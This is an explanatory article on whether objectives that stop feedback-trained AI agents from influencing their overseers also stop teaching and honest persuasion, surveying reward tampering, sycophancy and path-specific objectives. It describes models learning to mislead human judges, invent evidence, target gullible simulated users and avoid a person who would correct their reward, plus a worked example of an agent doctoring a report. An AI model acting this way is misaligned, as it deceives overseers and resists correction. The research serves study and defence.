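# Whether blocking an AI agent's influence on its overseers also blocks teaching and honest persuasion

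## Why an agent trained on feedback gains by influencing the people who give it

Many AI systems learn how to behave from people's judgments of their output. A person compares two answers and picks the better one, or presses a thumbs-up button, and training then makes the system more likely to produce what people approved of. This person is an overseer, meaning anyone whose ratings, corrections or instructions determine what the system is rewarded for. The system is an agent, in the sense used in economics and computer science, because it chooses actions to score well on an objective.

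An agent trained on feedback can raise its score by doing better work or by influencing the overseer whose opinion sets the score. Researchers have therefore proposed objectives under which such influence earns the agent nothing. But good advisers also influence people when they correct a mistake or argue honestly for a better plan, and an agent that gains nothing from changing anyone's mind may have no reason to do either. How much these objectives would discourage teaching and honest persuasion depends on exactly what they block, and therefore on where the incentive to influence comes from.

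### From ratings to reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, scoring the result with a number called the reward, and making high-scoring actions more common. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good rule for computing the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on joint work with DeepMind, describes an early method for learning the rule from human judgments. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. Occasionally, a person watches two short clips of it and chooses the one that looks more like a backflip. A program fits the reward function that best explains these choices, and the robot trains against that function. The person then compares new clips where the program's predictions are least certain. About 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to produce a backflip.

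The same post describes a failure in which a robot hand being trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp to the evaluator, so it earned the same reward as a real grasp. The team fixed this particular problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

Developers now train chatbots in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward reflects what the developers want, such as a correct program. The human reward is the rating a person gives with limited time and attention. The training reward is an automatic copy of the human reward, usually a model fitted to people's past choices, and it is the only one that training directly increases.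 The overseers' weaknesses carry over into this copy.

Wen and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and had 45 people judge the output from before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, they approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often, and answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often depending on the reward model, but correctness barely changed. The judges' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The question-answering models had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming result is partly due to the set-up. The experimenters lacked enough human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, but they chose that rule because their judges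 checked programs in roughly that way.

Something similar has happened in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with people when they should be corrected. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was probably one contributor. It believed that this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check.

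### Causal influence diagrams

These failures came to light only after training. A causal influence diagram lets a designer look for the incentive beforehand. It is a graph of causes and effects that marks the agent's decisions and what the agent maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses squares for decision nodes and diamonds for utility nodes, which hold the agent's reward. Everything else relevant is a round chance node. Solid arrows run from causes to their effects, and dotted arrows run into a decision from anything the agent can see when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

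*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The choice of posts is the decision and the clicks are the utility node. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks through a chance node for the user's opinions after reading, because a post can change the user's interests. Another chance node represents the user's opinions before reading.

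On such a graph one can ask which variables the agent has a reason to influence. An instrumental control incentive is an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its reward. Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, splits this into two conditions: the agent can influence the variable, and it can gain reward by doing so. The exact version in *Agent Incentives* uses a counterfactual. Let $U$ be the agent's total reward, $X$ the variable in question, and $pa^D$ whatever the agent sees when it decides. For an alternative decision $d$, let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while the agent's real decision went on affecting everything else. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

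$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D].$$

Suppose the agent acts in the best way available to it, but its effect on $X$ alone is altered. If the expected reward changes, the agent was earning some of its reward through that effect.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path, a route that follows the graph's arrows, from decision to reward. One can check this by eye. The user's earlier opinions affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the choice of posts, so the recommender has no such incentive to influence them. The user's later opinions do lie on a path from the choice of posts to clicks, so a recommender might gain by showing posts that stir strong emotion, if emotional users click more predictably.

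Under the rule, there is no incentive without a path, whatever numbers are attached to the graph. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow marks a dependence that could exist but may not. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### The path through the overseer's judgment

Put any piece of work in place of the posts and a rating in place of the clicks, and human feedback has the same structure:

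**agent's action → overseer's judgment → rating**

An overseer has to look at an agent's work before rating it, and looking at the work can be enough to change the overseer's mind. The agent can therefore influence the overseer even if they interact only once, exchanging one answer and one score. Repeated interaction gives the agent more chances to influence the overseer, but the incentive does not depend on it.

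In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on approval from simulated users, who were played by other language models. In one setting, a single-turn imitation of therapy, users described a temptation such as drug use. When the simulated users approved of replies that went along with the temptation, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users were gullible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. The experimenters wrote the gullibility into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how common such people are. It does show that the incentive to influence users can shape an agent that never plans to exploit it, because the training method found these replies by random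 sampling and reinforced whatever scored well.

Influence on an overseer can also outlast a single rating when the ratings are used to train or update the reward function. Feedback tampering means influencing that human data in ways the designers did not intend. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors give the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes a person on one square, the person corrects the function to reward diamonds. Tiles elsewhere change directly which objects are rewarded. The designers assume that the agent will neither avoid the person nor step on the tiles. An agent that maximises the reward it receives breaks that assumption so that both objects are rewarded, and then collects both. Avoiding the person counts as tampering, as does using the tiles, because the designers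 relied on the agent doing neither.

### What overseers reward

How hard the path pulls, and in which direction, depends on what overseers give high marks for. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for a user who holds a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief before RLHF, and let $\beta$ measure how hard training pushes towards high reward. When $\beta$ is small, training changes that share by approximately

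$$\beta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}),$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average rewards for answers that endorse the belief and answers that correct it. A model that almost never endorses it gives training little to amplify. If overseers pay more for correction than for agreement, the same process makes correction more common. Harder training complicates the picture, because a few endorsing answers with exceptionally high reward can then outweigh a lower average.

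Human raters seem to favour agreement less than is usually assumed in discussions of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far the answers in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers in one collection, 8.6 among public voters in another, and 1.5 among annotators from five countries in the third. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When the user took an invalid moral position, the public voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the international annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

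That weakens the claim that human feedback in general teaches flattery. But it is less reassuring about particular overseers, because the model in the simulated therapy setting adapted to the 2% who could be exploited.

### Ada and the two reports

The following example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the difficulty. Ada oversees an agent that must deliver one of two designs, X or Y, and she rates whichever it delivers. With what she knows now, she would rate X 6 and Y 2. If she saw the real test results, she would rate X 1 and Y 9, which is what the designs are truly worth to her. If she saw a doctored report praising X, she would rate X 10 and Y 0. The agent has the test results and can send her an honest report, a doctored one, or nothing. Its reward is Ada's rating, minus 1 if it sends the honest report or 0.5 if it sends the doctored one.

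| Message to Ada | Design | Her rating | Cost | Agent's reward | True worth to Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | X | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Silence | Y | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Honest report | X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest report | Y | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Doctored report | X | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Doctored report | Y | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 9 |

An agent that maximises Ada's actual ratings sends the doctored report and delivers X. Ada gives X full marks, though it is worth 1 to her, and the agent's reward is 9.5. The honest report with Y would have brought it 8, and silence with X would have brought it 6.

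Ordinary feedback still gives this agent a reason to teach. If it could not doctor the report, its best choice would be the honest report and design Y, and Ada would get the design worth 9. The same would happen if doctoring lowered the agent's payoff by more than 2. But the agent has a reason to teach only when telling the truth gives it a higher payoff than keeping quiet. If the real results would have led Ada to rate Y 6 instead of 9, the honest report would give the agent a payoff of 5, and it would do better to keep quiet and deliver X, even if it could not doctor the report.

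The formal test for an instrumental control incentive gives the same result for both kinds of influence. If the agent sends the doctored report and chooses design X, but Ada judges X as she would have after silence, she rates it 6. The 0.5 for the report is still deducted, so the agent's reward drops from 9.5 to 5.5. If the agent cannot doctor the report, its best choice is the honest report and design Y. When Ada judges Y as she would have after silence, she rates it 2, and the reward drops from 8 to 1. The agent has an incentive to influence her judgment in both cases, and in the second case that incentive leads it to tell her the truth.

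Both reports affect Ada's rating by the same path, from the agent's message through her judgment. If her ratings also train the reward function, only the doctored report is feedback tampering, on the fair assumption that the designers meant her to judge from accurate information. But some proposed remedies act on the path itself, and so don't distinguish the two reports. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent only on those effects of its actions that do not run through a protected variable, such as a person's beliefs. Definitions of manipulation differ on what makes the doctored report worse. A designer would need an objective that removes the agent's reason to falsify the test results but keeps its reason to show them to Ada.

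## Three meanings of blocking influence: forbidding it, penalising it, and removing the reason for it

Blocking an agent's influence on its overseer can mean forbidding the influence, penalising it, or removing the agent's reason for it. Each usually relies on a baseline, a default behaviour the agent could have followed instead, such as doing nothing. Let $Z_\pi$ be the course of the overseer's judgments when the agent follows a policy $\pi$, and $Z_{\text{base}}$ their course under the baseline.

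Forbidding influence means requiring $Z_\pi = Z_{\text{base}}$, so that the overseer's judgments evolve as they would have without the agent. Penalising influence allows the judgments to depart from that course, but the agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda D(Z_\pi, Z_{\text{base}})$, where $D$ measures the distance between the two courses and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Removing the reason for influence means calculating the reward as if the judgments had followed $Z_{\text{base}}$, whatever course they actually take. An agent trained this way may still change the overseer's mind, but doing so does not affect its reward.

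The definitions compare two courses rather than two fixed opinions because people's standards change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces the usual single reward function with a family of them, so the same event can score differently depending on which function the person holds at the time. The AI's actions can change that function.

A strict ban on influence would leave an agent very little it could do. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that any system for choosing what to show people will have some influence on their preferences. An overseer who reads an agent's report likewise learns something from it, so the ban would stop Ada's agent from sending the honest report as well as the doctored one. The agent would also have to prevent or reverse any shift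 in the overseer's views that its work would cause as a side effect. A designer could allow small shifts, but would then need a way to measure them, which a penalty also requires.

### Penalising changes in what people want

Carroll and colleagues built such a measure for recommender systems. Using records of what users saw and chose, they train a model to predict how preferences would change under a recommender that hasn't been deployed. They then compare the predicted change with "safe shifts", meaning preference changes they are willing to trust. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, ideally the way preferences would evolve if the user could see all content and choose freely. Nobody can observe such a user, so the researchers substitute one who receives random recommendations.

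If $x_t$ is the item a user picks at time $t$, $u_t^\pi$ the preferences the recommender has induced by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences the user would have had under a safe shift, the distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^\pi - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Each product is how much someone with those preferences engages with the item. Suppose a recommender turns a lover of chamber music into a follower of celebrity gossip and then recommends gossip. The person now enjoys items that would have bored them before, so $D$ is large.

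Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. They made the users more predictable in some regions of the preference space, so that a recommender could gain by moving users into those regions. One type of recommender optimised for long-run engagement and the other for only the next click. The table gives the total engagement each produced, valued according to three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | By induced preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
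|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next click, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender scored best when judged by the tastes it had given people and worst when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a reduction the paper calls slight. The sum of the three scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it, with each part weighted equally. A high total shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. The result held in a harder test, in which the recommender trained only against the learned model of users. When judged by the true simulated users, the penalised version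 scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36.

A penalty leaves the overseer's or user's preferences on a path from the agent's action to its reward, so the agent can still have an incentive to influence them, now by keeping them where they are. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system blindly minimising departure from initial preferences would actively try to keep people's preferences static. Using natural shifts as the baseline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a user might watch one recommended video on beekeeping and take up the subject, which random recommendations would hardly ever have led to. The new interest lowers the recommender's reward, so the recommender gains by showing something else until the interest fades. Carroll and colleagues also concede that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

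An agent penalised for influencing people tries not to influence them. An agent with no incentive to influence people does not try to influence them, but it also does not try to keep them from changing. Farquhar and colleagues draw this distinction when they describe their agents as not intending to affect the protected part of the world. Several designs aim to remove the incentive, and they differ in what they substitute for the judgment the agent could have changed.

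### Agents that use today's reward function

The simplest replacement for a reward function that can change is the one in force when the agent makes its decision. In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, the agent could change its reward function by stepping on certain tiles, or avoid a person who would have corrected it. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ the reward function at each later moment. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine agents that maximise $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead. Such an agent scores every possible future with the function it has now, so rewriting the function earns no extra credit.

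After a correction, however, the agent will act on the new function. An agent that takes this into account when it plans has a reason to stop the correction, since its later self would otherwise work towards something else. In the grid world, this agent has no reason to inflate its reward, so it keeps away from the tiles, but it also avoids the person overseeing it and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version, which plans as though its present function would also govern all its later choices. This version gains nothing by avoiding the person, so it lets the correction happen, adopts the new function and collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

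The guarantee for this version assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and that each reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force. The first assumption can fail if outsiders can inspect the agent's reward function, because the agent might then gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. According to Everitt and colleagues, ignoring later changes to the reward function is better only when protecting it from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

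A frozen preference model applies the same idea to a person's tastes. *Agent Incentives*, the paper with the rule about directed paths, proposes that designers learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and use it to provide the reward. A post that changes the user's opinions can't change the frozen model, so there is no longer a path from the choice of posts through later opinions to reward. Unlike the agent that uses today's function, which takes up each correction once it has been made, the frozen model stays the same until the designers replace it.

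### Learning a reward function without steering it

Both designs start from a reward function that already exists. Often the agent has to learn what people want while it is acting, and then it may be able to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking yields a reward of 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and medicine yields 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

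Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed, $\mu$ a possible environment, and $\eta$ a rule that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ in each environment. The process is uninfluenceable if some such rule satisfies

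$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's experience affects what it learns only through $P(\mu \mid h)$, its belief about which environment it is in. The child's learning process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either parent then reveals which world the child lives in.

A process has a weaker property, called unriggability, if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the agent might learn, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the goal still depends on whom the child asked, so the process is influenceable.

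Unriggable learning can go badly wrong. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The agent is still equally likely to end up with either function, so the process is unriggable. An agent that maximises reward makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

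Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, and so the same best behaviour. However, the matching process can involve strange reward functions. In the case of the two independent parents, when both would answer "banker", the right goal under the matching process is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The definition of uninfluenceable requires only that the agent cannot alter the goal, so the goal need not be one that anyone would endorse.

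A riggable process, one that fails even the weaker test, can make an agent act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child adopts. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" still asks the mother, because that leads to a score of 9 rather than 1. Yet whether judged by the banker's goal or the doctor's, the child would have done one point better by asking the father.

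Direct learning is one of two ways Everitt and colleagues describe of making the learning process uninfluenceable. The agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and whatever the overseer says or does as evidence about it. It has no reason to corrupt evidence that it relies on, and in the grid world it goes to the person as soon as it can. But the designers must specify in advance how the overseer's behaviour depends on what she wants, including after the agent has interfered with that behaviour. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

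The other way uses a counterfactual reward function, the one the overseer would have arrived at had the agent followed the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own and put that in. If it is told to maximise the function that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but the note doesn't change what would otherwise have been written.

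The experimenters compared this design with ordinary learning in a small grid world. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and lost 0.1 for each step. Under the baseline the agent walked to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking either of them. Its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, and it took the money, which gave a reward of 4.9 by that mixed goal and −0.1 by the correct function. The counterfactual agent went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When each parent's answer was an independent coin toss, the ordinary learner asked the father, who was nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned an average of 2.45 by the correct function, while the counterfactual agent earned 5.0. These gaps measure how much reward influenceable learning loses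 if the mother is right, but they can't show that the baseline picked the right parent, because the experimenters used the baseline to define what was right.

Counterfactual learning has practical limits too. The agent has to predict how the overseer would have updated the function, which works only if she reacts to events the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. The agent may also ignore a correction she makes if she would not have made it under the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand.

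Under both designs, the agent can still have a reason to affect what the overseer says, because it gains from making her feedback more informative. Everitt and colleagues think this will often be desirable, but they also give an undesirable example, in which the agent forcefully interrogates the overseer to learn her preferences.

### Rating one action while taking another

Decoupled approval changes how the agent collects feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a setup where the agent proposes an action, a person rates the proposal, and the agent acts only after that, so the action cannot corrupt its own rating. Waiting for a person at every step would be impractical, so the method uses randomness to get a similar effect.

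In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$. It carries out one of them, $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$. It asks for approval of the other, the query $k$. The overseer's true approval is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is any distortion that the action has caused. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely. Since $a$ and $k$ are independent, the average update splits in two:

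$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so raising some must lower others. The distortion therefore cancels on average. In ordinary training, however, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so an action that inflates the feedback receives the inflated score and becomes more common.

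Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent gathers apples. The feedback is transmitted as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
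| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradients and Q-learning are two standard training algorithms. The 6% in the last row is the accidental rate, measured on an agent with nothing to gain by touching the blocks, and decoupled approval with policy gradients brought tampering down to that rate. Much of the improvement came before decoupling. Training the agent to maximise approval of its next action alone cut the rate from 78% to 18% or 26%, because such an agent doesn't seek out chances to tamper. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a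 little at a time, which the detector missed. Each result averages only two training runs, and the approval came from a program that had learned the task with uncorrupted feedback, not from a person.

The proof assumes that a distortion shifts every query's score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, since an action might raise the feedback only for queries about that action. Ada's doctored report is an example, because it raises her rating of design X and lowers her rating of Y. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the protection may survive if the agent rarely tries such actions, but they have not proved it.

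### Ignoring the path through the protected state

Farquhar and colleagues put these designs into one framework. They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. It may be impossible, or unethical, to rank them, and a designer may not trust anyone's ranking enough to build it into a machine. Something can also be subtle for other reasons. The law might forbid an agent to aim at a particular market price, for instance, even if its designers could easily specify the price they wanted.

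The path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues propose ignores whatever effects an action has through the delicate state, $\mathbf{Z}$. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $\epsilon$ the chance events that affect the outcome. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon)$, the total reward that follows from $a$. The path-specific agent maximises the expected value of

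$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon).$$

The extra subscript replaces the delicate state by $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, the value it would have had under the default action. Everything else responds to the action the agent is considering. In effect, this turns the test for an instrumental control incentive into a training objective. The agent's reward no longer depends on its effect on $\mathbf{Z}$, so the agent no longer has an incentive to control $\mathbf{Z}$.

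Designers can estimate the replacement value by simulating how the delicate state evolves under a policy they trust, by writing down a rule for how it usually evolves, or by holding the state at its present value. In each case, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive to influence the state returns. The earlier designs are special cases of this approach.

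| Design | Delicate state | Value the objective uses for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that uses today's reward function | The reward function | Its value at the time of the decision |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences recorded in the model |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | The one the baseline would have produced |
| Decoupled approval | The feedback mechanism | Its value under a separate draw from the agent's own policy |

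The barging example illustrates the objective. An agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

The ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short path and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues also calculate an "oracle" return, the score a designer would give who had thought to deduct 11 points for barging, and by this measure the agent scores −1. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as though the person were still on the path, so in its evaluation barging opens no route. It goes the long way and earns 1 by both measures. The oracle return is available only because the example is so simple. A delicate state is one for which nobody can write down the right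 deduction.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent sees this at its next decision and takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43 and its oracle return fell to 0.9.

### Influence without an incentive

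An agent with no incentive to influence people can still harm them by influencing them accidentally. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive gives safety only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet.

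Their second experiment uses a state that is not stable. It simulates content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article, and is taken from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues. The systems earn a reward for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in whatever the systems show them. Every ten steps the best-scoring systems replace the worst, and over time the surviving systems attract predictable users and make their tastes more predictable still. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but let the systems influence their loyalty, on the view that a service may try to keep customers by serving them well.

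They then changed the score that decides which systems survive, so that it used baseline preferences instead of the preferences the system had produced. All three ways of estimating the baseline reduced the drift in preferences over 2,000 steps without meaningful harm to accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Some drift remained because, in this simulation, seeing a topic is enough to make people like it more, so preferences drift even when the recommendations are completely random. An accurate recommender causes faster drift than a random one, whether or not it has an incentive to, because it shows each user the same topics again and again.

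Carroll and colleagues' simulation supports the same conclusion. Their next-click recommender did not plan ahead, so it had no reason to prepare users for later clicks. It still moved their preferences in the same direction as the long-run recommender, though less strongly. Both simulations are limited as evidence about people because the experimenters wrote the rule for how preferences change.

Side effects can also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues consider a case where the content that best suits a user's current outlook would also radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's politics would then steadily radicalise the user by doing its job well. Removing the incentive stops the agent from searching for ways to change people, but it doesn't prevent changes that result from doing the task well.

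The remaining protection depends on how stable people's judgments are. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that stability is a reasonable assumption for parts of the world that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes the reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. A single harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable. They regard stability, however, as a matter of degree, and only evidence about how an agent ordinarily behaves can support a claim that a state is stable.

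## What happens to teaching under each design

An agent that gains nothing by changing its overseer's mind can still do so. Whether it does depends on what it would have to give up and on whether the change serves some other purpose. Ada's case is simple enough to work out under each design.

Ada starts out rating design X 6 and design Y 2. The honest report would change her ratings to 1 and 9, the designs' true worth to her, and the doctored report would change them to 10 and 0. An agent's score is the rating its objective uses for the design it delivers, minus a penalty for any message it sends. The penalty is 1 for the honest report and 0.5 for the doctored one.

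### Ada's case under each objective

| What the agent maximises | Ratings used for X and Y | Agent's best choice | Its score | True worth to Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's actual ratings | Whatever she gives after the message | Doctored report, X | 9.5 | 1 |
| The same, minus a penalty for moving them | Whatever she gives after the message | Silence, X | 6 | 1 |
| Ratings frozen beforehand | 6 and 2 | Silence, X | 6 | 1 |
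| Decoupled approval | 6 and 2, in the end | Silence, X | 6 | 1 |
| Counterfactual ratings, silent baseline | 6 and 2 | Silence, X | 6 | 1 |
| Counterfactual ratings, baseline that reports test results | 1 and 9 | Silence, Y | 9 | 9 |
| Direct learning of Ada's interests | 1 and 9 | Silence, Y | 9 | 9 |

The frozen model holds the ratings Ada gave before the agent sent anything. If the agent sends the honest report and delivers Y, Ada is delighted, but the model still gives Y a 2 and the agent scores 1. If it stays silent and delivers X, it scores 6. A counterfactual reward function with a silent baseline leads to the same choice, because without a message Ada would have gone on preferring X. So does a path-specific objective whose default action is to send nothing. All three agents act on Ada's mistake, though they don't make it worse. An ordinary agent with no means of forging a report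 would have served her better by sending the honest report and delivering Y.

If the baseline is an agent that routinely forwards test results, the objective uses the ratings Ada would have given after reading them, so the agent delivers Y. It doesn't send the honest report, because that would subtract 1 from its score and Y would be scored 9 either way. Ada gets the right design without learning why it is right, and she would still rate it 2. Direct learning has the same result if the agent already knows what she would want if she understood the tests.

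Under decoupled approval, the agent also stops sending messages, but more slowly. Suppose the agent draws two combinations of message and design and carries out one. Its reward is Ada's rating of the design in the other combination, minus a penalty for that combination's message. Ada reads only the message from the combination the agent carried out, so the message in the combination she rates lowers the reward without affecting her rating. Training therefore makes messages rarer. Her ratings settle at 6 and 2, and the agent delivers X.

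A penalty for moving Ada's ratings is larger for the honest report than for the doctored one, because her ratings were badly wrong and the honest report moves them further. Movement here is the total distance of both ratings from where silence would have left them. The honest report takes X from 6 to 1 and Y from 2 to 9, a total of 12. The doctored report takes X from 6 to 10 and Y from 2 to 0, a total of 6. At any penalty weight, the doctored report with X scores higher than the honest report with Y, and above a weight of 7/12 the agent prefers silence to both. The table uses a weight of 1.

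With the reporting baseline, the same penalty has the opposite effect. Ada's ratings are now 12 away from the baseline after silence, 18 away after the doctored report, and 0 away after the honest report. At a weight of 0.1, the honest report with Y scores 8, the doctored report with X 7.7, and silence with X 4.8. This agent teaches Ada because the penalty is measured from a baseline that includes teaching her. For the same reason, it would avoid telling her anything the baseline left out.

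The designs that remove the incentive to influence Ada don't forbid the honest report. If sending the report carried no penalty, the direct learner would score 9 either way, so its objective would not determine whether it sent the report. Ada might also find out by accident, for example if Y arrived with documents that she happened to read. But the agent has no reason to make an effort to tell her.

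### What a learning agent still wants from its overseer

Agents that learn what their overseer wants do keep one reason to influence her. Everitt and colleagues derive it for direct learning from three assumptions about the data she provides, such as ratings and corrections:

- The data are private to the agent, meaning that they do not directly affect the later state of the world.
- The data carry information about what she wants and none about how the world works.
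- The agent's reward does not depend directly on the data.

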